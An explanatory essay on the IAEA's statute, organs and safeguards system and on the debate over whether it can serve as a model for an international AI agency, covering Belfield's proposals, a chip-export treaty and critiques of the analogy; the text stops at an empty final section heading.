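# The IAEA as a model for an international AI agency

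## What the IAEA is and how it is organised

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna that inspects civilian nuclear programmes and helps states use nuclear technology. Since 2023, company leaders, scholars and diplomats have proposed a similar agency to do roughly the same for artificial intelligence (AI), another dangerous technology, and others have called the model unworkable.

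The IAEA's Statute, the treaty that created it, came into force on 29 July 1957. Article II gives the organisation two objectives. It must seek to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity", and ensure, "so far as it is able", that nobody uses the assistance it gives or supervises for a military purpose. The IAEA therefore both promotes nuclear technology and polices it, an arrangement known as the dual mandate. The two tasks are joined because, according to the IAEA's 1965 safeguards rules, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), peaceful nuclear technology is "closely coupled" with the technology for making weapons material. For example, a plant that enriches uranium for reactor fuel can also enrich it for a bomb.

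Under the Statute, the policing objective covers only help that passes through the IAEA and any other activities that states ask it to monitor. The drafters pictured something like a bank for nuclear material. Members would deposit spare uranium or plutonium, members with a project would apply for some, and inspectors would check the material where it was used. Under the Statute, joining the IAEA does not by itself oblige a state to let inspectors into a nuclear programme it developed on its own.

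Much of the IAEA's work falls outside inspection, including writing safety standards, training specialists and helping countries that want nuclear power. When Director General Rafael Mariano Grossi opened the yearly meeting of members in September 2026, he gave examples ranging from cancer experts training doctors in Africa to safety staff on the front lines in Ukraine, and also mentioned the inspectors' "silent work" (Global Issues, *IAEA chief underscores commitment to nuclear safety and verification*, 2026).

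### The three organs

Every member state has a seat and one vote in the General Conference, which meets each September. It may discuss anything within the scope of the Statute. Its power to decide is more limited:

- It elects part of the Board of Governors and approves the Board's choice of Director General.
- It admits new members and can suspend a member that persistently breaks the rules, in both cases only on the Board's recommendation.
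- It approves the budget or sends it back to the Board with comments. It cannot write its own.
- It can amend the Statute by a two-thirds vote, but an amendment takes effect only once two thirds of all members have ratified it at home.

Decisions on money and suspensions also need two thirds of the votes, while most other questions need a simple majority. On everything else, the General Conference can only make recommendations. RIA Novosti's *Генконференция МАГАТЭ в этом году не приняла ни одной из пяти резолюций* (2026) reports, citing Russia's mission in Vienna, that members failed to adopt any of the five customary resolutions at the September 2026 session. They did adopt an Egyptian text calling for inspections at all nuclear facilities in the Middle East, as the Egyptian foreign ministry announced in Xinhua's *IAEA adopts Egypt-proposed resolution on monitoring nuclear facilities in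 Middle East* (2026). Because such resolutions are recommendations, neither outcome changed what inspectors may do or what any state must accept.

The same session admitted Timor-Leste as the 182nd member, according to Jornal Económico's *Timor-Leste adere à Agência de Energia Atómica* (2026). A new member must still deposit a formal acceptance of the Statute. Timor-Leste appears to have done so by 24 November 2026, the date of the IAEA's *States' Participation in Major Agreements* (2026), which lists 182 states, including Timor-Leste, without the asterisk that marks non-members.

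The Board of Governors runs the IAEA between these yearly meetings. Thirty-five member states sit on it, some because of their advanced nuclear technology and the rest by election. Angola, for instance, won a seat for 2026 to 2028, as reported in allAfrica's *Southern Africa* (2026). The Board meets five times a year, according to ABC 17 News. It approves inspection agreements and the publication of safety standards, appoints the Director General and recommends the budget. Under the Statute, only the Board can judge whether a state has broken its inspection agreement.

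The Secretariat is the IAEA's staff, including its inspectors. The Director General leads it for a four-year term and works "under the authority of and subject to the control of" the Board; Grossi has held the post since December 2019. Staff may not seek or take instructions from any government, and members promise not to try to influence them. Staff also may not disclose industrial secrets they learn on the job. An inspector at a commercial enrichment plant sees information that would be useful to the owner's competitors, and states would be unlikely to admit inspectors without that rule.

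### Its standing beside the United Nations

The IAEA has its own members, budget and governing bodies, so it is a little misleading to call it the UN's nuclear watchdog, as news reports often do. In an agreement between the two organisations, in force since 14 November 1957 and printed in the IAEA's *The Texts of the Agency's Agreements with the United Nations* (1959), the UN recognises the IAEA as an "autonomous international organization" under the UN's aegis. If the UN General Assembly passes a resolution about the IAEA, the IAEA has to consider it and, on request, report what it did in response, but the agreement doesn't oblige it to comply.

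The agency's firmer duties are to provide information. It reports on its activities to the General Assembly each year. Global Issues' *UN nuclear watchdog highlights Iran, Syria and Ukraine as key global tests* (2025) describes the October 2025 session at which Grossi did this. The agency must alert the Security Council when the agency's work raises a question of international peace and security, and give the Council information on request. It must also report to both bodies whenever a state has broken its inspection obligations.

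IAEA membership is also separate from UN membership. The Holy See and the Cook Islands belong to the IAEA but not to the UN. North Korea joined the IAEA in 1974 and withdrew in 1994, according to the IAEA's *List of Member States*, but has remained in the UN.

### The Statute and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The IAEA's Statute created its inspectorate, but joining the agency does not oblige a state to accept inspections of its whole nuclear programme. For most states, that obligation comes from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came into force on 5 March 1970. The NPT counts five countries as nuclear-weapon states because they had tested a bomb before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other party promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and, under Article III, to accept IAEA safeguards, which are the accounting, monitoring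 and inspections used to check that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons.

The IAEA and the NPT have overlapping but different memberships. India, Israel and Pakistan belong to the IAEA but have never joined the NPT. A few small states, such as Bhutan, belong to the NPT but not the IAEA. They must still accept inspections, like any other NPT party without nuclear weapons.

A safeguards agreement under the NPT lasts as long as the state remains a party to the treaty, even if the state leaves the IAEA. North Korea's agreement, for example, remained in force after it left the agency in 1994. A state that wants to end inspections altogether has to withdraw from the NPT.

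The Statute forbids using material or help that comes through the IAEA for "any military purpose", whereas NPT safeguards aim only to keep material out of nuclear weapons and other nuclear explosives. Under the NPT, a state may therefore take material out of safeguards for a non-explosive military use, such as submarine fuel, if it tells the IAEA how much and agrees with it on how long safeguards will lapse.

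### Safeguards agreements and routine inspections

Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons promise to accept safeguards, and each agrees the details with the IAEA in a comprehensive safeguards agreement. This agreement covers all the nuclear material in the state's peaceful activities. These agreements closely follow the IAEA's template, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). For example, the *Agreement Between Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency*, in force since 15 May 1974, cites Article III of the NPT as its basis.

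In 2024, 190 states had safeguards agreements in force with the IAEA, according to figures that Japan's nuclear research agency, JAEA, took from the IAEA's yearly statement. Of these, 182 had comprehensive agreements, and 137 of those had also accepted the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access. Three states outside the NPT had agreements covering only particular facilities and materials, and the five nuclear-weapon states had voluntary agreements covering facilities they chose themselves. Three NPT parties had not yet brought into force the comprehensive agreement the treaty requires.

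The stated aims of a comprehensive agreement are the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" and deterrence through the risk of early detection. A significant quantity is roughly enough to make a bomb. Nuclear material here means plutonium, uranium and thorium. Full safeguards begin only when the material is pure enough to enrich or make into fuel, so they do not cover mines and ore mills.

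The state first counts its own nuclear material. It divides its facilities into accounting zones, records what enters and leaves each zone, takes stock periodically and reports to the IAEA. The opening stock, plus arrivals and minus departures, should equal the stock found at the next count. Any gap is called "material unaccounted for". Some gap is normal because no one can measure the contents of a large plant exactly, so the IAEA has to judge whether measurement error could explain it.

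Routine inspections check the figures a state reports. The IAEA tells the state which inspectors will visit which facility, and when. It gives at least 24 hours' notice for plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, and a week for most others, though it may make some visits at random without notice. On site, the inspectors compare the state's reports with the plant's own records. They count and measure the material themselves, take samples for analysis, and check that the plant's instruments are correctly calibrated. Between visits, cameras and tamper-evident seals let inspectors keep an unbroken record of where verified material is ("continuity of knowledge"). Afterwards, the IAEA tells the state what it found and, for each zone, how much material remains unaccounted for and how accurate that figure is.

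The 1972 template limits what inspectors can do. A state can reject individual inspectors and have its own officials accompany the rest. Inspectors may not operate equipment themselves and have to ask the plant's staff to do it. On a routine visit they may go only to points in the plant that the state and the IAEA have agreed in advance. The template also caps annual inspection time, at a sixth of a person-year for each reactor and at least one and a half person-years for a plant that works with plutonium or more highly enriched uranium. If the IAEA thinks a state's information is inadequate, it can seek a special inspection at other places, but it must first consult the state and get its agreement to the wider access. If the two disagree and the matter is urgent, the Board can call on the state to act without delay.

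According to the IAEA, its inspectors carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field in 2024, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations.

### From an inspection to the Security Council

Suppose an inspector finds that a plant's uranium does not match its records, and the state cannot explain the gap. The inspector reports any breach to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board. If the Board decides that the state has broken its agreement (a non-compliance finding), it calls on the state to put things right at once and reports the matter to all IAEA members, the General Assembly and the Security Council. If the state does not act within a reasonable time, the Board can cut off IAEA assistance and ask for the return of materials and equipment, and the General Conference can suspend the state's rights as a member. Only the Security Council can decide on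 harsher measures, such as economic sanctions, and it is not obliged to act.

This procedure comes from Article XII of the Statute, whose drafters had in mind states that receive IAEA assistance. Comprehensive safeguards agreements include it and also let the Board report a state to the Security Council when the Board finds that the IAEA is "not able to verify" that no diversion has taken place. The Board can do this without proof that material went into a weapon, but it must consider how much assurance the inspections have already given and allow the state every reasonable chance to reassure it.

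The Board can also request reports. It asked the Director General for a full assessment of Iran's possible undeclared nuclear material by spring 2025 at the latest, and he responded with the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). A state can take most disputes over how the IAEA interprets its agreement to arbitration, but not a Board finding that the IAEA is unable to rule out diversion.

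## The case for an AI agency built on the IAEA

In May 2023 three leaders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, proposed a body like the IAEA for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *Governance of superintelligence*, a post by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, suggested that any project above a certain level of capability or computing power should answer to an international authority. The authority could inspect systems, demand audits, test whether developers met safety standards and restrict the release of models. The post said that tracking computing power and electricity use would help. Companies could start by voluntarily following the rules the agency would probably set, and national governments could then make them compulsory. The agency would concentrate on threats to human survival and leave other matters, such as what a chatbot may say, to individual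 countries.

Altman returned to the idea in February 2026 at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. According to The Standard, he said the world "may need something like the IAEA for international coordination of AI" and that such a body should be able to respond rapidly as circumstances change. He also warned that centralising AI in one company or country "could lead to ruin". He stressed coordination and speed, whereas the 2023 post had stressed inspection.

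Some senior diplomats have drawn on the same precedent. In 2023 The Elders, a group of former world leaders then chaired by former Irish president Mary Robinson, said that the AI industry could not be left to regulate itself and called for a global system modelled on the NPT and the IAEA. In September 2026, Robinson and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, another international inspectorate, argued in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI.

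The day before their article appeared, Ivonne A-Baki, an Ecuadorian-Lebanese diplomat whom Tonga had nominated for UN Secretary-General, said that governments should regulate AI in the same way as nuclear weapons. She wanted the United States and China to agree on the technology's future but did not propose an agency, according to Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026). ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) reports that the Security Council had still not agreed on a candidate in early December.

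Serving leaders have been more cautious about the form an agency might take, and none of their statements commits a government to admitting inspectors. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, and for a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). On 24 November the current Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked the Security Council for common methods to "evaluate and verify risks", backed by independent oversight. He named nuclear energy among the technologies that people trust because their makers have to answer for them (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). He wants a framework for managing AI risks within a year (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management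 framework within a year*, 2026).

### The argument

The fullest case for an agency is in Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), which the Cambridge researcher finished in September 2024 and posted online in July 2025. Combined with the other proposals, it gives an argument with four premises:

1. Advanced AI could cause a catastrophe that crosses borders, so a country cannot protect itself just by regulating its own companies.
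2. Rival states will not take each other's word that they are developing AI safely, so they need an independent inspector.
3. Training frontier AI takes scarce and highly visible hardware, which gives an inspector something to check.
4. The United States and the Soviet Union both joined such an agency in the middle of the Cold War, so rivalry between great powers does not rule one out.

If all four are true, states have a reason to build an AI agency and some prospect of succeeding.

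Supporters worry about catastrophes such as cyberattacks and biological weapons made with a model's help. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) adds a permanent loss of human control over AI. Someone could use a model trained in one country to attack another, and criminals or spies could steal a model from a developer with poor security. People outside the West also worry that AI risks cross borders. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, argues that one country's rules can do little to contain AI risks, yet no country can escape them. It counts about 400 AI incidents worldwide in 2019 and more than 7,900 in 2024. Most of these concerned matters such as digital security, privacy and transparency, so the count shows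 that harm from AI is spreading but is of little use for estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

Competition between countries creates the need for an inspector. Safety measures take time and money, and a government that imposes them on its own companies will worry that others are not doing the same. Belfield imagines a country setting itself up as a "compute haven", the AI equivalent of a tax haven, where developers could train models without oversight. ("Compute" means the computing power used to train and run AI.) A rival's promise would not be enough, since a secret training run might bring a large commercial or military advantage. An inspector could offer some reassurance without either side having to trust the other.

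The practical case depends mostly on the claim about hardware. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of states that coordinates controls on nuclear exports, covers goods that each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. Many steps in making advanced AI chips involve only one to three companies, according to Belfield. He and his colleagues estimate that these chips make up about one in 400,000 of all chips, so inspectors could ignore nearly all the world's computers. He thinks only five to ten companies are big enough to matter, so inspectors could ignore the rest. He likens training a model to enriching uranium, since both require an input that is hard to produce and a large plant that is hard to hide.

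Supporters cite the IAEA's founding during the Cold War mainly to answer the objection that cooperation between rivals is hopeless. The agency began in 1957 with limited powers, and its early safeguards applied only to research reactors and small power reactors. To them, this suggests that states can found an agency without first agreeing on intrusive inspections, and can strengthen it later.

### Belfield's International AI Agency

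Belfield would give his International AI Agency three tasks: setting safety and security standards, checking that developers meet them, and spreading the benefits of AI. He copies the IAEA's dual mandate almost word for word, so the agency would promote frontier AI while ensuring, as far as it could, that nobody developed or released it unsafely. Countries with little AI industry might receive training and computing infrastructure.

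The scheme starts with national law. Governments would require companies to give notice before any training run above a threshold, which Belfield puts at 10²⁶ calculations and expects to rise. Later, governments could also require a risk assessment for each run, protection against theft of the model, reports on how large data centres use their chips, and safety tests before release. Regulators might eventually have to approve a run before it starts, as they already do for rocket launches. The threshold uses compute as a proxy for danger because nobody can be sure before training what a model will be able to do, but a company knows roughly how much compute it plans to use.

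The international agency would then grow out of these national systems in five stages:

1. National AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test models, examine the newest ones for dangerous abilities. Belfield expected them to do this for GPT-5 and its competitors during 2025.
2. The institutes pool data and staff through their international network. If they all agree on the best way to run a particular test and use it at home, they have in effect created a standard.
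3. Governments agree on wider safeguards at the regular AI summits. They might decide, for example, what level of risk calls for extra precautions, and how well a developer must guard a model at that level.
4. The agency starts checking compliance from a distance. At first it compares what companies publish with what they promised and with independent test results. It then tries out remote monitoring of chips.
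5. Inspectors visit the largest data centres to confirm that nobody has tampered with the monitoring. They might look only at randomly chosen chips or racks, to protect trade secrets.

Belfield describes one form of remote monitoring that would send coded challenges to random chips. A chip that failed to reply in time might be busy with an undeclared training run. The inspector would learn whether the chip was in use but not what it was doing. The test, which is still a proposal, would do a similar job to the seals the IAEA already uses.

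The agency would monitor particular companies and data centres, much as the IAEA monitors particular plants. Belfield contrasts this with a rival proposal for an international body that would certify whole countries' regulations. He sees the two as points on a spectrum, with the early stages of his own proposal, which rely heavily on national institutes, between them.

He doubts that China would join, because of general hostility between China and the United States, Chinese anger at US controls on chip exports, and Western fears of espionage. He therefore thinks an agency of US allies is more likely, and in the same paper he proposes that those allies build frontier AI together. This seems to me the part of his plan that fits the general argument least well. An agency of allies could stop its members from undercutting each other, but the United States and China, the two rivals with most reason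 to doubt each other's word, would still have no common inspector.

### A treaty on chips

The NPT gives states a practical reason to accept IAEA inspections. Under Article III, its parties may not supply nuclear material, or equipment for processing it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless the material is under safeguards. Belfield wants an equivalent for AI, which he calls a Secure Chips Agreement. Members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. A country that returned to compliance could start buying again.

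He expects this threat to be effective because advanced chips go out of date within a few years, or even months, so a country could not stockpile them and then leave. The main suppliers are also in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which are friendly to each other. An agreement among those five would be enough to start with, whereas the NPT needed wide membership to work.

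The agreement would begin with a register of advanced chips, each with its own identity number. Belfield thinks reports from six companies (NVIDIA, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough for a basic version. Sellers would then keep a record of who was responsible for each chip, and auditors would check a random sample. If a chip went missing, the last recorded holder would have to explain why.

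Manufacturers would later build controls into the chips. One control could estimate a chip's location from how long the chip took to respond to a signal. Another would slow or disable the chip unless an outside party kept renewing its permission to run. Exports would depend on compliance with the agency's rules only at the final stage.

Belfield accepts that such a treaty would have drawbacks. It would encourage smuggling, home-grown chip industries and training methods that need less compute. Large buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent it, much as some states resent the privileged position of the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states. China might see it as hostile. He replies that the export controls in place when he wrote already created these problems and cut China off from advanced chips without offering a way to regain access.

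### Replies to critics

One objection to the IAEA model is that AI is intangible. Inspectors can weigh uranium, but a trained model is a file that anyone can copy. Belfield replies that this may be true of the finished model but is "certainly not true" of the process that produces it. He calculates that by 2030 a frontier training run could use 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4 did. The data centre would need tens of millions of top-end 2024 chips and 5 gigawatts of power, about as much as the largest nuclear power stations produce. An agency could therefore monitor the training run, just as the IAEA monitors enrichment plants.

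This answers only part of the objection, because it helps little once someone has copied or stolen a model. It also assumes, as Belfield acknowledges, that progress will continue to come largely from more compute. He says his proposals would be "much less motivating" if developers found much more efficient methods or learned to spread training across many small sites.

Another objection is that the IAEA has failed and so should not be copied. Belfield, citing a 2023 review by Maas and Villalobos, answers that most assessments find it remarkably successful at building agreement on safeguards, promoting nuclear energy and monitoring for non-compliance. He also notes that 92 per cent of UN members belong to it. The agency's record in particular countries is better evidence than the membership figure, since membership alone does not bring full inspections.

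He also responds to the objection that governments agree far less about the dangers of AI than they did about nuclear weapons in 1957. He sees considerable agreement already that frontier AI could threaten national security, though he admits that scientists have not settled how dangerous future models will be. Testing should help settle that question, which is one reason he puts the national institutes' tests first.

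### Using the same tools to stop development

Belfield's agency would let frontier AI development go ahead under supervision, while Al Ramiah and colleagues want governments to be able to halt it. They propose a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that would prevent anyone from training a model with more than an agreed amount of compute. They name the NPT and the IAEA as one precedent, alongside the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which states coordinate export controls on arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses.

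They propose many of the same tools as Belfield, including chip registers, export controls and chips that need regular permission to run. They add limits on chip production. The rules would set a ceiling, licences and hardware limits would block most violations in advance, and auditors would look for the rest. They stress that all of these parts are necessary, since companies would ignore the ceiling without enforcement and could secretly evade it without audits.

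A fixed ceiling would become too high as developers learned to do more with less compute. Al Ramiah and colleagues therefore want a panel of experts to revise it regularly. The panel could lower it if a new model matched an older one's performance with fewer calculations. Belfield, by contrast, expects his threshold to rise, because he uses it to select the few largest projects for inspection. The IAEA is a closer precedent for his plan than for a pause, because its inspectors check how states use enrichment plants but do not forbid states to build them.

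## The case against using the IAEA as a model

### The 2023 critiques

OpenAI's leaders proposed an agency like the IAEA for superintelligence in May 2023. By the end of June, three nuclear specialists had rejected the idea in two articles that contain most of the arguments critics still use.

In *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* (2023), Ian Stewart, who runs the Washington office of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (CNS), granted that the model looks reasonable at first sight. But he argued that urgent threats had driven the growth of nuclear safeguards, and that states act together only once they agree on what a threat is and that it is credible. He said nobody had yet established a credible path by which AI could destroy the world. Digital Watch's summary of the argument, *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?*, adds that private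 companies dominate AI and that AI is hard to safeguard because it is intangible. It recommends identifying the specific paths to catastrophe before designing controls.

Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, written for the London think tank Chatham House, also began by comparing the dangers of the two technologies. The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what nuclear weapons do, and Afina and Lewis cited calculations that fewer than 100 of them could make the Earth uninhabitable. They saw "no hard scientific evidence" of a comparable risk from AI. They worried that talk of extinction was drawing attention away from harms researchers had already documented, especially to ethnic minorities and people in developing countries.

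Afina and Lewis also argued that AI would be harder to contain than nuclear materials. Nobody can build a nuclear bomb without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and inspectors can detect tiny traces of either. AI is mostly software, and companies design it for mass use. Afina and Lewis acknowledged that training a model can take enormous computing power, but thought the spread of trained models, above all open-source ones, would make AI difficult or impossible to contain.

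They suggested instead an international agency that would gather evidence, like the UN's climate panel, or a larger role for the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which regularly revises the world's radio rules. For products, they preferred something like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), with staged releases, audits and risk assessments.

### What has changed since 2023

The claim that there is no credible path to catastrophe is much harder to defend now than it was in 2023, when Stewart could say that many people were picturing something like Skynet, the military computer in the *Terminator* films. Rebecca Gibbons's *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026) lists more specific dangers that experts have since described, including biological weapons made with a model's help, cyberattacks on vital infrastructure and a takeover of the internet. The Russian news site Lenta.ru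 reported that Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, raised the internet scenario in September 2026 and proposed a plan to slow development.

Governments have also moved towards the agreement that Stewart thought necessary. In July 2026 the British foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper, wrote, also for Chatham House, that AI could become the "greatest security challenge of the next decade", according to The Next Web's *UK’s Cooper warns of an AI ‘Hiroshima’ and calls for global rules*. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that she accepted that nuclear agreement came only after Hiroshima, and argued that the world must not wait for an AI equivalent. She gives the same account of the history as Stewart, but thinks governments can act earlier this time. The 21 leaders who called for mandatory testing in September 2026 apparently think so too, though they have not agreed on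 inspections.

The argument about materials has become weaker for training, because the largest models are trained in data centres that outsiders can see. It has become stronger for finished models. In *Unleashing AI for Peace*, Pan and Cheng (2025) point to DeepSeek, a powerful Chinese model that was cheap to train, runs on local hardware and is open for anyone to modify. They conclude that powerful models are no longer limited to billion-dollar companies. Afina and Lewis had warned about this kind of spread.

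Afina has not changed her mind. She and Stewart both spoke at a February 2026 briefing listed in *The nuclear–AI nexus* (2026), a page from UNIDIR, the UN disarmament research institute where she works. Global Security Review's *Navigating the AI and Nuclear Nexus* (2026), which appears to describe the same event, reports that she called the comparison unhelpful because nuclear materials are limited and tangible while AI is digital and everywhere. Stewart said there that AI would not help states build nuclear weapons they could not otherwise build, because it cannot produce the material and there is no evidence that language models can pass on the hands-on skill. His argument addresses only one path to catastrophe. CNS (2023) repeated his conclusion about the IAEA in November 2023, and neither he nor Lewis appears to have publicly revisited it since.

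### Doubts from Grossi and Kozyulin

The IAEA's own Director General, Rafael Grossi, told RIA Novosti in July 2026 that he was no great supporter of what some people call "AI governance". He said the world of algorithms was too complex for anyone to put everything happening in Russia, China and the United States "in one bag" and claim to be managing it. He preferred a practical approach based on some common criteria, and wanted to work with the leading companies to obtain certain minimum guarantees, as the IAEA works with Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation.

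Grossi was then a candidate for UN Secretary-General and was promising dialogue with everyone. Russia, China and the United States can each veto a candidate, so he had a reason not to call for inspectors in any of them. His remarks are also a stronger argument against a world regulator than against an inspectorate. The IAEA does not manage nuclear power in those three countries either, and it inspects only the facilities they offer. Common criteria and minimum guarantees resemble the early stages of Belfield's plan.

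Vadim Kozyulin, of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told Lenta.ru in October 2026 that an AI counterpart to the IAEA was unlikely, because governments would struggle to control the technology's spread. States may keep their most advanced work secret. AI has a vast number of users, often serves both civilian and military purposes, and can be built into many other systems. He added that the Pentagon's attitude would matter, since American officers know how hard such fast-moving technology is to control.

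Kozyulin called verification "practically impossible", but he was referring to calls for a comprehensive ban. An inspector enforcing a ban would have to find every violation, however small. Inspectors under Belfield's proposal would look only at the few largest training runs, so the number of users would matter much less, though secrecy would still be a problem.

### A review of the nuclear analogy

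*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Sophia Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. Many discuss the IAEA as a model, and most of those also stress its limits. Common criticisms are that the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its rules, that software is harder to monitor than nuclear material, that AI develops faster than institutions can respond, that private companies play a leading role in AI, and that states disagree about the risks.

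Hatz still considers the analogy valuable because authors use it for more than finding an institution to copy. It gives them concepts for describing rivalry between states, makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, and provides warnings. For example, the United States proposed in the Baruch Plan of 1946 that an international body should control all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. One of the reviewed works concludes that rivals will not regard an AI scheme as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

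The review also shows where the nuclear comparison is misleading. Scholars tend to reject the label "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, because AI is a technology with many uses and not a particular weapon. Chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. Releasing a trained model also has no direct nuclear parallel.

Her verdict is favourable partly because of how she chose her sources. She looked for works that draw recommendations from the nuclear field and excluded those that discuss the analogy without examining a nuclear case or theory in enough depth. Such a search will mostly find authors who think the comparison is worth making. Even so, she reports that many of them agree with the critics on the narrower question of whether to copy the IAEA.

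The criticisms she collects amount to three separate objections: the technologies differ, the politics differ, and the IAEA itself performs poorly. Critics often treat them as one, but each could be true without the others.

### The technologies differ

*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025), published in the online magazine AI Frontiers, gives the fullest recent version of this objection. It begins with how widely people use AI. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and the most important use of nuclear technology in world politics is the bomb. AI has uses in almost every industry, most of them commercial. Klyman and Piliero (2024) note in *AI and the A-bomb* that ChatGPT alone gained 100 million users within months.

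Horowitz and Kahn also describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody else can get. In AI, the closest equivalent is advanced chips, because few companies can make them. But smugglers have moved large numbers of restricted chips to China, and Chinese companies may eventually learn to make their own. Better algorithms also reduce the need for chips. If open-source models only slightly behind the best are good enough for most business, military and criminal purposes, an agency that controls the best chips will miss many of the important uses of AI.

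Horowitz and Kahn's last point is that a state either has nuclear weapons or does not, and even an old, crude bomb transforms its position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with performance. This is a particular problem for inspectors, because the IAEA can plan its work around a significant quantity of nuclear material, but AI has no obvious equivalent. Horowitz and Kahn concede that superintelligence might be different if it gave its creator a lasting lead, though they call the concept unproven. This concession is important because superintelligence was what OpenAI's leaders wanted their agency to oversee.

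AI also reaches its users differently from nuclear technology. In a *Foreign Affairs* essay that Gibbons quotes, the nuclear analyst Ankit Panda and Chris LaRoche argue that nothing in the nuclear world compares to releasing a powerful tool to the public, which can then improve it. Gibbons notes that the head of a single company can decide to release a model, and that the harm may come later, from whoever uses it.

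AI's many uses do not by themselves rule out an inspectorate, which could ignore most of them, much as full nuclear safeguards do not apply to uranium mines. The objection would be decisive if developers could build the most dangerous models without large, detectable amounts of compute, or if models already in circulation were so dangerous that supervising new ones made little difference. DeepSeek is evidence that strong models can be cheap, but it does not show that the most advanced ones can be. Horowitz and Kahn expect control over chips to be only temporary, but they also say that export controls gain time, and an agency might still be useful while that control lasts.

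Some critics of the IAEA model would rather rely on bodies that set standards for widely available technology, such as the FDA, the ITU and the International Civil Aviation Organization. Those bodies suit products that companies sell openly, but they offer less help against a secret project, the problem that led others to propose the IAEA as a model.

### The politics differ

Even if inspectors could see everything they needed to, states might not let them in. In *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda 2026), a more sympathetic article, Panda and James McKeon write that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, and they expect the same for AI. They also complain that AI writers confuse two kinds of nuclear inspection. IAEA safeguards check a country's civilian programme, while arms-control verification lets rival states check that each is keeping an agreement with the other, such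 as a limit on the number of weapons. Arms control may be the closer precedent for the United States and China, which want reassurance about each other.

*Proving the Negative* (Mark Daley, 2026) describes the 1963 negotiations between Washington and Moscow over a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted seven inspections a year. The Soviets offered three. Each number was a political judgement about how much doubt a government could accept, and inspections also gave the other side a chance to spy. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

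Daley then imagines the United States and China agreeing to declare every training run above a certain size. Both might accept this if they expected development to continue, did not think a small lead would last, and feared the cost of an emergency effort to catch up. But a country that expected its lead to become permanent would have no reason to warn its rival. Better inspection technology cannot solve this because, Daley writes, verification "cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint". It may even create new problems, since data that reassures a rival can also reveal secrets.

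Private companies further complicate the use of the IAEA as a model. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) argues that AI laboratories can change global security faster than states and international organisations can write rules. Still, a government can order a company to admit inspectors, so private ownership is a serious barrier only where governments are unable or unwilling to do that.

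If a leading AI state believes it can win a lasting advantage that inspections would endanger, no agency design would persuade it to join, and the political objection is decisive. The United States' resistance to binding rules on AI is consistent with such beliefs, but they can change. One work in Hatz's review argues that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both stood to gain from stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. On that view, an AI agency might become feasible later even if it is impossible now.

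### The IAEA performs poorly

In June 2023 Mike Watson of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, wrote that if the warnings about AI are correct and the remedy is an IAEA-style agency, "we're already doomed". Critics with this view point to Iraq, North Korea and Iran.

Afina and Lewis, who oppose the model, called the IAEA's safeguards "extraordinarily successful", with the exception of Iraq in the late 1980s. They credited the agency with helping to reverse violations everywhere except North Korea, and counted Iran as a success "thus far". Two years later Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, so Iran no longer supports their case.

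A poor record would be decisive only if the failures came from features that any AI agency would share, such as depending on states to admit inspectors and on the Security Council to punish violations. If they came from narrow inspection powers, the founders of a new agency could give it broader ones. The number of failures the world can survive also matters, because a few violators might be tolerable with nuclear weapons, but even one might be too many with superintelligence.

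Watson's argument therefore depends on the danger being about as great as OpenAI's leaders said, while Afina and Lewis argued that nobody had shown such a danger. A critic cannot use both arguments in full. An imperfect agency may be good enough if the risk is modest, and the milder alternatives that Afina and Lewis prefer look even weaker if it is extreme.

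## The case for borrowing parts of the IAEA

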